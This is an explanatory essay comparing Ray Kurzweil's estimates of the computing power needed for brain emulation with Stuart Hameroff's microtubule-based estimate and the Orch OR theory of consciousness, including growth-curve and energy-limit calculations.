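# Stuart Hameroff versus Ray Kurzweil on microtubules and brain emulation

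## Brain emulation and the microtubule theory of consciousness

Ray Kurzweil and Stuart Hameroff disagree about what it would take to reproduce a human mind in a computer. Kurzweil, an inventor, expects ordinary computers to match the brain within a few decades. Hameroff, an anesthesiologist, replies that the brain computes far more than Kurzweil supposes, inside its cells as well as between them. He also argues that consciousness depends on a quantum process that no computer program can carry out.

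The dispute between Hameroff and Kurzweil involves two separate questions: how much computation a brain performs, and whether computation is enough for consciousness. A brain could perform far more computation than Kurzweil thinks and still be only a computer. A machine that matched his estimate might also feel nothing, even if the estimate were exactly right.

Kurzweil made his name with machines that recognize text and speech and with music synthesizers. The cover of his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer* lists the US National Medal of Technology among his honors and gives his post at Google as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary. Hameroff spent part of medical school in the early 1970s studying cell division in a cancer laboratory, according to *Orch OR*, a page on his University of Arizona website. He then trained in anesthesiology, where a mentor convinced him that the best way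 to understand consciousness was to learn how anesthetic gases block it. Hameroff was at first open to putting minds into machinery, and in his 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* he suggested downloading consciousness into arrays of microtubules, the protein tubes he had been studying.

### Kurzweil's forecast

Brain emulation means running a model of a brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. The detail needed depends on the copy's purpose, and Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gives different figures for two aims.

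The less demanding aim is functional equivalence, which means reproducing what a brain region does without copying every physical detail of how it does it. Kurzweil compares this to an implantable artificial pancreas, which measures blood glucose and releases insulin to match, but doesn't need to simulate each insulin-producing cell. He thinks brains can be simplified in the same way, because most of the complexity of a neuron, or nerve cell, serves to keep the cell alive rather than to process information. Hameroff devotes much of his case to disputing that assumption.

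Uploading means emulating a particular person's brain so that the copy has that person's memories and character. Those depend on the state of individual neurons and their connections, so uploading requires more than a generic model of each brain region.

Kurzweil estimates the computing power needed for functional equivalence by scaling up from small pieces of the nervous system that engineers had already imitated in software. The roboticist Hans Moravec had studied the layer of the retina that detects edges and motion. It makes about ten million detections a second, and Moravec estimated that a computer needs about a hundred instructions to make each one equally well, or 10^9 instructions per second. The whole brain weighs some 75,000 times as much as that patch of neurons, which gives roughly 10^14 for the brain. Lloyd Watts, who modeled hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as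 people do requires 10^11 operations per second. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, and multiplying by a thousand gives 10^14 again. A simulation of 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum at the University of Texas took 10^8 operations per second, or 10^4 per neuron, which gives 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. Kurzweil rounds up to 10^16 to be conservative.

He treats the agreement between these results as a sign that they are about right. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because each result comes from scaling up a well-understood sensory or motor circuit by weight or number of neurons. If the rest of the brain does more computation per gram, all the results are too low.

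Kurzweil estimates the computing power needed for uploading from the number of connections in the brain. He multiplies 10^11 neurons by about 10^3 connections each to get 10^14 connections. Each can reset in five milliseconds, so together they handle around 10^16 signals per second. Simulations of single neurons suggested that capturing what happens in the cell at each signal takes about a thousand calculations, which brings the total to 10^19 operations per second.

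A simpler sum circulates more widely. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, present it as the conventional estimate:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 synapses per neuron × 10^2 switchings per second = 10^16 operations per second

Synapses are the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The synapse calculation gives the same number as Kurzweil's figure for functional equivalence, but he derived that figure differently, by rounding up from 10^14 and 10^15. The synapse calculation instead matches an intermediate step in his calculation for uploading, which he then multiplies by a thousand. Although the numbers match, the two men count different things. An "operation" is a computer instruction in the retina estimate and a biological event in the synapse calculation. Hameroff also counts events inside the neuron and arrives at 10^27.

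Kurzweil's figures for the two aims compare as follows:

| | Functional equivalence | Uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^16 | 10^19 |
| Memory | 10^13 bits | 10^18 bits |
| Hardware available for $1,000 | 2025 on trend, about 2020 with shortcuts | early 2030s |
| Success | by 2029 | end of the 2030s |

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s. Specialized chips and idle computers borrowed over the internet would bring the date for a $1,000 machine that fast forward to 2020. He expected software to lag the hardware by about a decade. A machine would achieve functional equivalence if it passed the Turing test, in which a human judge tries to tell the machine from a person. Uploading would also need microscopic robots to scan the brain from within its capillaries, which Kurzweil expected in the late 2020s.

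Kurzweil's date for uploading also depends on the shortcuts. Elsewhere in the book, he projects that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 operations per second in the early 2030s, a hundredth of what an upload requires. His figure for those years rises to 10^20 only when he includes specialized chips and borrowed machines.

Kurzweil's best-known date is 2045, when he expects the Singularity, his name for a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability. He calculates that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 operations per second, as much as ten billion human brains at 10^16 each. Worldwide spending of a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add a billion times the capacity of all human brains each year. AI Impacts reconstructs his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and describes the date as largely an extrapolation of hardware trends combined with a guess about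 how much computation it takes to disrupt society.

Errors in the estimate of the brain's computing capacity would change this date very little. Kurzweil assumes double exponential growth in computing power, in which the doubling time itself shrinks. If his estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, he writes, the Singularity would come about eight years late. A factor of a million would delay it by about fifteen years, and a factor of a billion by about twenty-one.

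That reassurance depends on the assumed growth rate. In 2005 a personal computer could perform a little over 10^9 operations per second, so it would have had to become up to ten million times faster to reach 10^16 by 2025. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the earlier book came out. He calculates the figures slightly differently in the two books and adjusts the later one for inflation, but hardware still seems to have improved more slowly than he predicted in 2005. He nonetheless keeps both the 2029 and 2045 dates.

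### Inside the neuron

The estimates so far treat a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs. Signals arrive at synapses on its cell body and on its receiving branches, the dendrites. If the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse down its output fiber, the axon.

Microtubules are the main structural parts of the protein scaffolding inside that cell. Each is a hollow tube 25 nanometers across, and they range in length from a few hundred nanometers to, apparently, meters in the longest nerve fibers. The wall usually consists of thirteen parallel columns of a peanut-shaped protein called tubulin, and a single neuron contains about 10^9 tubulins. Microtubules give cells their shape, serve as tracks for the motor proteins that carry cargo, and pull chromosomes apart when cells divide. Neurons do not divide once they have formed, so their microtubules can stay in place indefinitely.

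In the early 1980s, Hameroff proposed that microtubules compute, in addition to their established roles in the cell. Each tubulin protein has an electrical polarity. In his models, this polarity can point one of two ways, so the protein works as a switch holding a 0 or a 1. Neighboring tubulins influence one another, and patterns of switching travel along the tube. He and physicist colleagues simulated lattices of these switches and found that the lattices could process information and learn. The simulations show what microtubules could do if tubulins behaved this way, but experiments would have to show whether tubulins in living neurons do.

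This proposal was an argument about computational capacity. It made no claim about consciousness, and in its original form it did not need quantum computing. In *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'*, Hameroff (2014) recalls someone asking him how all that computation in microtubules, even if it occurred, would explain feelings, love or pain. He had no answer, and the person told him to read *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) by Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematician who later shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on black holes.

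Penrose had argued, from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, that human understanding is noncomputable, meaning that no algorithm could produce it, however fast the computer. He had also proposed a physical process that might lie behind it, but he had no structure in the brain where the process could take place. Hameroff says he had the opposite problem, a structure without a mechanism. He wrote to Penrose, and the two talked for several hours in Penrose's Oxford office in the autumn of 1992. They worked out the theory's main numbers on a trip to the Grand Canyon in 1994, after a conference in Tucson, and published it at length in 1996.

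### Orchestrated objective reduction

Penrose's mechanism is an answer to an old puzzle in physics. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, meaning in two states or places at once. Yet whenever anyone measures the particle, they find it in only one. Physicists disagree about what ends the superposition, or whether anything really does.

Penrose's answer is gravity. According to Einstein, mass curves space and time around it. An object in two places at once would therefore produce two curvatures at once, and Penrose holds that this arrangement is unstable. After a certain time it collapses by itself into one of the alternatives, with no need for an observer or a measuring device. He calls this objective reduction. The time it takes is roughly

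τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the superposition, roughly the energy it would cost to pull the two copies of the object apart against their own gravity. The more mass is in two places, and up to a point the further apart the places are, the sooner the collapse comes. Hameroff and Penrose give two extreme cases. A lone electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years or more, while a ten-kilogram cat would collapse in less than 10^-43 seconds. The formula yields an average, like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so any single collapse may come earlier or later.

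Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, places this process in microtubules. Signals reaching a neuron's synapses first set the states of its tubulins. Hameroff compared this to tuning an instrument, which is where the word "orchestrated" comes from. Tubulins then enter a superposition of their two states, which spreads across many microtubules, including those in neighboring neurons. During the superposition, the tubulins perform a quantum computation in which many alternatives develop in parallel. The positions of a tubulin's atomic nuclei differ by a few millionths of a nanometer between the two states, and this displacement of mass supplies the gravitational energy. After time τ, the superposition collapses and every tubulin settles into one definite state. According to the theory, this collapse is a moment of conscious experience, and the resulting states help determine whether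 the neuron fires.

In standard quantum theory, the outcome of a collapse is random. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that something noncomputable influences the outcome in the brain. If so, a program could imitate the steps leading up to the collapse but not the selection of an outcome, and an emulation would lack consciousness no matter how fast it ran. Kurzweil rejects this conclusion.

The theory requires the superposition to keep its quantum coherence, the definite relations between its parts, until τ has passed. This is hard for the brain because contact with the surroundings destroys those relations, a process called decoherence, and would cause an early, random collapse. Hameroff and Penrose accept that such a collapse would carry no thought or meaning.

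They also estimated how much of the brain a conscious moment would involve. They set τ at 25 milliseconds to match a brain rhythm of about 40 cycles per second that many researchers associate with consciousness, which gives an E_G of about 4 × 10^-33 joules. Displacing one carbon nucleus by its own diameter contributes roughly Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of the nucleus and a its radius. Adding up the contributions of the nuclei in the protein, they found that some 2 × 10^10 tubulins would have to be in superposition together, which is as many as about twenty neurons contain. In superconductors, however, only a small fraction of the material takes part in the quantum state. If 0.1 percent of the tubulin in each neuron took part, the superposition would involve 20,000 neurons.

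Other researchers had estimated that groups of 10,000 to 100,000 neurons are active in conscious thought. Hameroff remembers the match with this estimate as the point when he and Penrose felt they had a serious theory. The match is not strong evidence, because they chose the 25 milliseconds to fit a known rhythm and borrowed the 0.1 percent from superconductors. A share of 1 percent would have given 2,000 neurons, which is below the estimated range. Hameroff and Penrose call their numbers "extremely rough".

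## Kurzweil's rebuttal in The Singularity Is Near

Kurzweil replies to Penrose and Hameroff in chapter 9 of *The Singularity Is Near*, which addresses the main criticisms of his forecast. He begins with the neuroscientist Christof Koch's joke that quantum mechanics and consciousness must be related because both are mysterious, then makes six arguments. He doubts that the brain does any quantum computing, but argues that his forecast would hold even if it did.

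Kurzweil's account leaves out much of the theory. He describes microtubules as quantum computers that try every combination of values at once, and he reports Penrose's view that nothing can be conscious without quantum computing. He doesn't mention objective reduction, or the noncomputable influence that Penrose and Hameroff suspect is present at the moment of collapse. He also gets the history wrong when he says Penrose proposed microtubules after critics pointed out that neurons were too big for quantum computing. Nautilus reports that it was Hameroff's idea to place quantum coherence in microtubules.

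### Evidence for quantum computing in the brain

Kurzweil finds little evidence that microtubules perform quantum computing or that such computing contributes to thought. He relies on two scientists, one of whom is the MIT professor Seth Lloyd. Lloyd told an interviewer in 2002 that the brain is "a hot, wet place" and a poor setting for quantum coherence. He guessed that the brain works mostly by classical means, and he thought a large enough computer that modeled all the neurons, dendrites and synapses could probably do most of what brains do.

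Lloyd proposed the first technologically feasible design for a quantum computer, according to MIT Technology Review's *Seth Lloyd* (2006). He also argues that the universe itself is a quantum computer, so he is not reluctant to find quantum computing in nature. Still, his remark was an expert's guess in an interview, unsupported by measurement or calculation.

The other scientist is Anthony Bell, a computational neuroscientist, who wrote in 1999 that there was "no evidence" of large-scale quantum coherence in the brain like that in superconductors. But Bell also makes much the same complaint as Hameroff. In a passage that Kurzweil quotes in chapter 4, Bell writes that the molecular processes inside neurons matter so much that nobody should treat the neuron as a separate level of computing. Bell also concludes that no machine can model the brain, which Kurzweil disputes just before he turns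 to microtubules.

Hameroff and several colleagues had already proposed an answer to the problem of heat and moisture. They suggested that pathways inside tubulin line up with spiral patterns in the microtubule wall, and that this arrangement could support quantum effects resistant to decoherence (Hameroff 2002). Nobody had observed such effects surviving in a living neuron, so Kurzweil's doubt was reasonable on the evidence available in 2005. Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* also objects that there is no known mechanism for protecting microtubules from decoherence.

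### Abilities that might need it

Kurzweil adds that nobody has suggested human abilities require quantum computing. Penrose had in fact made a stronger claim, that no computer program could match human understanding. His argument starts from Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose argues that a mathematician who trusts the rules can see that one of these statements is true, so the mathematician's understanding can't consist of following those rules. He applies the same reasoning to any other set of rules. The argument also covers standard quantum computers, because a conventional computer can in principle imitate them, however slowly, so Penrose looks for new physics.

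The philosopher John Lucas made a similar argument, and PBS's *Was Penrose Right* gives two objections to it. People can feel certain and be wrong, so a sense of knowing is not a proof. And even if people did have this power, connecting it with consciousness would take a further argument.

Kurzweil responds in the next part of the chapter, without naming Penrose. The mathematician Alan Turing showed that some well-defined problems have answers that no program can reliably find. Kurzweil replies that people can't reliably find them either, and that machines can guess and use rules of thumb just as people do. This reply counters the view that people can solve all such problems, but Penrose claims only that people can see one truth that a given set of trusted rules misses. His claim is more vulnerable to the first objection, since the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent and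 could be mistaken.

Kurzweil also argues from the brain's memory capacity that it needs no extra machinery. He estimates that an expert masters about 100,000 chunks of knowledge in a field, such as the board positions a chess master recognizes. If those make up 1 percent of what a person knows, the total is 10^7 chunks. At a million bits each, a figure he bases on his experience building pattern-recognition systems, they would fill 10^13 bits. He calculates that the brain's connections can hold 10^18 bits, a hundred thousand times as much, so even a large error in the bits per chunk would leave enough capacity. The calculation doesn't address Penrose's case for a quantum process, which is about understanding rather than memory.

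### Building the same thing in a machine

Kurzweil argues that if the brain does quantum computing, then quantum computing is physically possible, and nothing suggests that only living tissue can do it. Small quantum computers already seemed to work in 2005. Hameroff and Penrose offer little resistance to this argument. Hameroff (1998) introduces quantum computing in the brain through proposals to build quantum computers, and Penrose looks for an explanation of consciousness within physics.

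The argument shows that some machine could do what the brain does, but not that an ordinary computer could, and Kurzweil derives his dates from the falling price of ordinary computing. In chapter 3 he reports that quantum computers had only about ten qubits, the units that can be 0 and 1 at once, and that adding more was proving difficult. He writes that even a machine with hundreds of qubits would suit only special purposes, though it would have capabilities that "cannot be emulated in any other way." If the mind depended on such capabilities, the price of conventional chips would be a poor guide to when anyone could reproduce it.

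A standard quantum computer might not be enough either. Orch OR requires a superposition that displaces enough mass to collapse by itself in a fraction of a second. Kurzweil's example of a qubit is the spin of a single electron, which has far too little mass to collapse that quickly by Penrose's formula. Engineers would have to build a machine that puts far more mass into superposition. Kurzweil's argument allows for such a machine, but he does not forecast one.

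To get from "some machine" to "an ordinary computer," Kurzweil argues more generally that the brain is made of matter, that matter follows laws mathematics can describe, and that algorithms can simulate the mathematics to any degree of precision. Many computer scientists would agree. Scott Aaronson (2016), in *Can computers become conscious?*, describes the default view in his field as "obviously yes," because people are machines that obey the laws of physics. Penrose can accept that the brain obeys mathematical laws, but he denies that an algorithm can simulate all of them, because he expects the physics of collapse to be noncomputable. Kurzweil assumes that an algorithm can simulate them all and offers no argument about collapse.

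### Copying a person closely enough

Some people took Penrose's ideas to rule out uploading for another reason. Quantum theory forbids a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so if a person's mind depended on such states, no upload could be exact. Kurzweil replies that a copy need not be exact, since people change from one minute to the next and remain themselves. He argues that a copy would be good enough for any conceivable purpose if it differed from the original no more than the original differs from himself a minute later. Better technology could then reduce the difference to a second's worth of change, and eventually to a microsecond's.

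This is a good reply to the worry about perfect copies. Healthy brains change a great deal. In chapter 4, Kurzweil describes how Karel Svoboda and his colleagues watched neurons in mice grow new spines, tiny projections that can form synapses. Most of these spines lasted only a day or two. Even Orch OR supports his reply. In the theory, each superposition collapses after about 25 milliseconds and leaves every tubulin in a definite state. Quantum theory doesn't forbid copying definite states, and a memory that outlasts the collapse would presumably have to be stored in them.

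Kurzweil's standard measures only the size of a difference, not its kind. A minute of normal change mostly preserves a person's memories, whereas copying errors of the same overall size could destroy some of them. The person also still has a living brain after that minute. If consciousness depended on collapses in microtubules, a digital copy could have all the person's memories and feel nothing.

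### Models that leave microtubules out

Kurzweil's most concrete evidence comes from working models of nervous tissue. Lloyd Watts's model of hearing, which supplied one of the estimates behind the 10^16 figure, follows sound along five parallel pathways. It starts at the cochlea in the inner ear and includes the brain regions that compare a sound's timing and loudness at the two ears. The software runs in real time and can pick out one speaker from background noise. Watts reproduces what each region does to the signal without simulating individual neurons, which reduces the computation needed by orders of magnitude. Kurzweil discloses that he advises Watts's company, Audience.

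Researchers at the University of California at San Diego connected electronic neurons to living ones from spiny lobsters. Signals in the mixed network were erratic at first and then settled into a stable pattern, as they do in a network of living neurons. Kurzweil calls such results strongly suggestive, though not definitive. The University of Texas team tested its simulated cerebellum on a standard learning task, in which people hear a tone, feel a puff of air on the eyelid, and eventually blink at the tone alone. After some tuning, the simulation learned in a similar way. When the team removed parts of it, the results resembled those from rabbits with a damaged cerebellum.

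These models count against the idea that neural circuits need microtubule computing to do useful work. They provide much less evidence about consciousness, because people locate sounds and learn to blink largely without conscious thought. Kurzweil describes the cerebral cortex, which he holds responsible for most conscious thinking, as the least understood part of the brain. Researchers had preliminary models of two visual areas and still had thirty-six others to study. The lobster experiment is also limited because the living neurons in the mixed network kept their microtubules.

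### How long added complexity would delay the forecast

Finally, Kurzweil supposes that microtubules do matter and works out the delay. If they made neurons a thousand times more complex, computers would reach the brain's capacity about nine years late. A factor of a million would mean seventeen years, and a factor of a billion about twenty-four. His endnote refers readers to two charts of computing's growth in chapter 2. The book's appendix gives the formula that he fitted to twentieth-century computers:

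S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. With simple exponential growth, the power of ten would rise by the same amount each year. In this formula, the part of the exponent that depends on the year is multiplied by 3.4 every century, so the power of ten rises by more each year. The doubling time is about fourteen months in 2000, eleven in 2023 and eight in 2046.

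Setting S to 10^16 and solving for the year gives 2023. Multiplying that target by each factor and solving again reproduces Kurzweil's delays closely:

| Added complexity | Operations per second | Year by the formula | Delay by the formula | Kurzweil's figure | Delay with a steady 17-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^16 | 2023 | – | – | – |
| Thousandfold | 10^19 | 2031 | 8.6 years | 9 years | 14 years |
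| Millionfold | 10^22 | 2039 | 16.4 years | 17 years | 28 years |
| Billionfold | 10^25 | 2046 | 23.5 years | 24 years | 42 years |

For the same factors, Kurzweil estimated that the Singularity would be delayed by eight, fifteen and twenty-one years. Delays should be shorter for a later target because growth accelerates in the formula.

The last column shows how much depends on that acceleration. Kurzweil's 2024 figure is an improvement of about 11,200 times since the earlier book, or one doubling roughly every seventeen months. The formula implies a gain of more than 200,000 times over the same period. At a steady seventeen months per doubling, a billionfold error would cause a delay of more than four decades. Hameroff's estimate is a hundred billion times Kurzweil's.

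In *Appendix L* of his own book, the historian Michael Bess argues that ever-faster exponential growth can't last in practice and that Kurzweil's reasoning soon becomes absurd. Kurzweil answers this kind of objection by saying that the physical limits are remote, since a one-kilogram computer could in theory perform 10^42 calculations per second. But he also expected conventional chips to stop shrinking before 2020, so the growth behind all three delays would have to come from three-dimensional molecular computing, which existed only as separate laboratory demonstrations when he wrote.

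The delays also assume that microtubules add only conventional operations, but quantum computing could add far more. By Kurzweil's account, a thousand qubits can represent 2^1,000 combinations at once, or about 10^301. A conventional computer could never work through them one by one, because he puts the capacity of the entire universe at about 10^90 calculations per second. Conventional computers can use shortcuts for some quantum computations, but Orch OR involves billions of tubulins. If they computed together in this way, Kurzweil would need quantum hardware to emulate a brain, and he could no longer use his growth curve for conventional computing to predict a date.

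### Whether the copy would be conscious

The six arguments support claims about what machines will be able to do and how closely they could copy a person. None of them rebuts the claim that a system without quantum computing cannot be conscious, because Hameroff could accept that a machine matched every human ability and still deny that it felt anything.

Kurzweil returns to consciousness later in the chapter, in a reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Kurzweil answers that the whole system understands Chinese, just as he understands English although none of his neurons does. He thinks consciousness may likewise emerge from a pattern of activity, whatever material carries the pattern. He doesn't claim to have proved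 this. He thinks no objective measurement can establish whether anything is conscious, and that people can offer only persuasive arguments.

In a letter to Searle, Kurzweil applies this view to a snail. Even if scientists found a feature, x, in people whenever they were conscious, and then found x in a snail, the snail might still lack a second required feature, y, that nearly all people have. His candidates for y include complexity, organization and "the quantum properties of our microtubules." He uses these examples to show the limits of evidence and doesn't endorse the microtubule idea, but by his own reasoning he can't rule out Hameroff's position.

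Hameroff faces the same difficulty, because without a way to measure consciousness, he can't show that a machine lacks it. Experiments could find quantum coherence in microtubules without showing that consciousness requires it. Kurzweil predicts that most people will eventually accept humanlike machines as conscious, but he calls this a political and psychological prediction, not a scientific or philosophical one. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he said at the 2009 Singularity Summit that a machine could pass the Turing test without quantum computing, then asked separately whether consciousness might need quantum phenomena.

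## Hameroff's estimate of the brain's computing power

Hameroff's figure of 10^27 operations per second comes from multiplying three numbers:

10^9 tubulins per neuron × 10^7 switchings per second = 10^16 operations per second per neuron

10^16 operations per second per neuron × 10^11 neurons = 10^27 operations per second

By this count, a single neuron does as much computing as Kurzweil allows for a whole brain.

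### Origins of the estimate

Hameroff's estimate is older than Kurzweil's book. In his 2014 memoir, Hameroff traces it to his 1980s simulations, which treated the microtubule as a cellular automaton, a grid of simple units that all update at the same time.

Hameroff's group based the clock for their automaton on the work of the physicist Herbert Fröhlich, who had predicted that proteins sharing a regular arrangement and a voltage would oscillate together. They treated each oscillation as one step of the computation. The speed of the supposed computer was therefore an assumption of the simulations, based on a theoretical prediction, rather than a result.

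At the time, Hameroff was arguing against AI researchers in general, who expected a computer to do whatever brains do once it reached 10^16 operations per second. He told them to look inside the neuron, and recalls insisting, "Simulate a paramecium before worrying about a brain!" In a 1998 paper, he compared his estimate of 10^27 with a synapse count of about 10^17, for which he cited Moravec.

Stuart Hameroff criticized the Singularity in a talk at Google called "A New Marriage of Brain and Computer: Why 'The Singularity' Is Bogus." The *PRESS* page of his website lists the talk under 2012, but the events site Upcoming (2007) announced it in September 2007. The Daily Grail's *The Skunk at an Atheist Convention*, which links to the video, also dates from 2007, since it places a November 2006 conference in the previous year. According to the announcement, neuroscience and computing had grown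 apart since the 1940s and 1950s, when researchers first likened neurons to electronic switches.

Hameroff's total has varied. A blogger who watched the Google talk, in a post also titled *A New Marriage of Brain and Computer*, gives his figure as 10^28 and compares it with Kurzweil's 10^16. The New Atlantis reported that he gave 10^25 at the Singularity Summit in 2009. In an undated podcast interview, Skeptiko's *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, he gives 10^26. *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will* (Hameroff, 2012) repeats the 1998 paper's 10^27 but gives it per neuron. The memoir also uses 10^27.

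| Occasion | Tubulins per neuron | Switchings per second | Operations per second per neuron | Operations per second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 paper | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^16 | 10^27 |
| Google talk, 2007 | – | – | – | 10^28 |
| Singularity Summit, 2009 | – | – | – | 10^25 |
| Skeptiko interview | 10^8 | 10^7 | 10^15 | 10^26 |
| 2012 paper and 2014 memoir | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^16 | 10^27 |

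The highest total is a thousand times the lowest. The 1998 and 2012 totals are both 10^27 only because the estimated number of tubulins per neuron rose a hundredfold while the estimated switching rate fell a hundredfold. Combining the two lower values would give 10^25 for the brain, and combining the two higher ones would give 10^29.

The estimate of how many neurons are involved in a conscious moment also stayed at 20,000 while its assumptions changed. The 1998 paper assumed that 10 percent of each neuron's 10^7 tubulins took part, whereas the later version assumes 0.1 percent of 10^9.

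For the slower switching rate, the 2012 paper cites experiments that found resonances in microtubules at frequencies from 10 kilohertz to 10 megahertz, and possibly higher. Hameroff uses 10 megahertz, but at 10 kilohertz the total would be 10^24. A resonance shows only that a microtubule responds strongly at some frequency, not that each tubulin flips between two states at that frequency or that the next step of a computation depends on the result.

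### The effect on Kurzweil's schedule

If Hameroff is right about 10^27 operations per second, Kurzweil's target is too low by a factor of 10^11. By Kurzweil's growth formula, that would mean a delay of about 28 years, about four years longer than for a billionfold error. A thousand dollars would buy a brain's worth of computing in 2051 instead of 2023. Extending Kurzweil's separate figures for the Singularity in the same way would move it from 2045 to around 2070.

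That is a long delay for someone who hopes to live to see the Singularity, but it hardly makes the idea bogus. Hameroff's number implies a much longer delay if computing grows at a steady rate. A factor of 10^11 is about 36.5 doublings, which would take 52 years at one doubling every seventeen months, the pace implied by Kurzweil's 2024 book, or 73 years at one every two years.

Measured trends have been slower still. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. They found that operations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the delay would be around 90 years. The choice of growth rate therefore changes the delay by some sixty years, while the full range of Hameroff's totals changes it by less than seven years under Kurzweil's formula.

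Consumer hardware has not clearly reached even the lower target. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 for $2,000 and performs about 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, so $1,000 buys about a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's 10^16. The card's rated speed is some thirty times higher with the much less precise numbers that many AI programs use, but that still falls short. Supercomputers passed 10^16 long ago, and the American machine Frontier reached 10^18 in 2022, which is a billionth of Hameroff's 10^27.

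### Capacity and use

In the 2012 paper, Hameroff calls 10^16 per neuron a "potential capacity," and in *Funda-Mentality* he likewise writes of "potential computational capacity." He doesn't say that anyone has observed neurons doing this much computing. The calculation assumes that every tubulin switches at every clock tick and that every switch contributes to the computation. The result is an upper limit, and the brain might use a tiny part of it or none.

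Kurzweil arrives at 10^16 by counting the computer instructions needed for a task, whereas Hameroff counts physical changes in the material. Applied to a computer chip, Hameroff's method would count electron movements, which nobody needs to simulate to run the chip's software on other hardware. The New Atlantis reporter objected at the 2009 talk that neither a brain nor a computer has a basic unit of operation, since one machine may need thousands of steps for what another does in one. That objection also weakens Kurzweil's figure, though his method at least ties the count to a task.

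Hameroff holds that microtubules influence the firing of neurons, and that firing controls behavior. If a neuron can signal 100 times a second and its tubulins together switch 10^16 times a second, there are 10^14 switchings for every possible signal. An emulation that aims only at functional equivalence has to get the signals right, along with slower changes such as those in the strength of synapses. Hameroff therefore needs evidence that a neuron's signals depend on all this switching. The ratio doesn't prove that most of it is dispensable, because a long calculation can end in a single yes or no.

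In the 2012 paper, Hameroff cites recordings from the cortex of awake animals in which the firing threshold varied widely from one pulse to the next, although the standard model treats it as fairly fixed. He suggests that processing in microtubules might account for the difference. But the threshold could also vary because of electrical noise, the neuron's recent activity, or inputs arriving far out on the dendrites. The recordings are consistent with an unknown influence, but they don't indicate that it performs 10^16 operations per second.

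The blogger who watched the Google talk had a simpler doubt, writing that if the brain performs 10^28 operations per second, people "don't seem to get much for that." The blogger conceded that consciousness might need all of those operations, since nobody knows how much computation it requires at minimum.

### The energy needed

Physics provides a stricter test. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has an unavoidable cost in heat. Erasing a bit means taking something that could be in either of two states and forcing it into one. The memory becomes more orderly, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to become more disordered in return. The least heat that can do this is

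E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Erasing 10^27 bits per second would therefore release at least 3 million watts, and the brain runs on about 20. Even Hameroff's lowest total, 10^25, would need 30,000 watts. Kurzweil's 10^19 for uploading would need only 0.03.

Landauer's limit allows a 20-watt brain at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, and only if all its power goes to them. That is up to 700,000 times Kurzweil's 10^16, so the limit allows a great deal of hidden computation. But by Kurzweil's formula, a factor of 700,000 would delay his forecast by about sixteen years instead of 28.

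Real neurons are far less efficient than this. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, calculated that sending a nerve impulse one millimeter takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules, more than a million times Landauer's minimum. Assuming 10 watts for useful work and one synapse per millimeter, he got 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. He combined this with estimates from synapse counts and the retina to get a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. Landauer's limit applies whatever does the computing, but Merkle's calculation supports Kurzweil's figure only if nerve impulses carry out the computation, which is the point in dispute.

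The limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so an operation is exempt if its input can be recovered from its output. Flipping a bit is reversible in this sense, but overwriting it without regard to its old value is not. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can in principle avoid the limit by proceeding in reversible steps. A quantum computation is reversible until someone measures it or it collapses.

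Hameroff's 10^27 is a poor fit for this exemption, because he derived it for ordinary, non-quantum switching. In models of that switching, the combined electrical force from six neighbors decides each tubulin's next state. Such a rule generally turns several different patterns into the same next pattern, so the lattice's earlier pattern can't be recovered. He could look for a reversible rule, but the tubulins would also have to switch with almost no friction in a warm, crowded cell.

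Orch OR, the quantum theory of consciousness that Hameroff later developed with Penrose, does not have this difficulty. In Orch OR, about 2 × 10^10 tubulins compute reversibly together and then collapse, roughly forty times a second. Even if resetting each one dissipated the full Landauer amount of energy, the total power would be a few billionths of a watt. Landauer's limit therefore counts against the number Hameroff uses to challenge Kurzweil's dates, but it has almost no bearing on Orch OR.

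### The paramecium

Hameroff's favorite evidence that cells compute without synapses is the paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims, finds food and mates, and avoids obstacles without a nervous system. He set out the case in *Quantum Coherence in Microtubules* (1994). When a paramecium bumps into something, it backs away by briefly reversing the beat of its cilia, the hairlike projections that propel it, then pivots and sets off in a new direction. Cilia contain microtubules and connect to a protein network inside the cell, and Hameroff proposes that this network serves as the paramecium's nervous system. In the 1998 paper he adds that 10^16 operations per second could account for such behavior.

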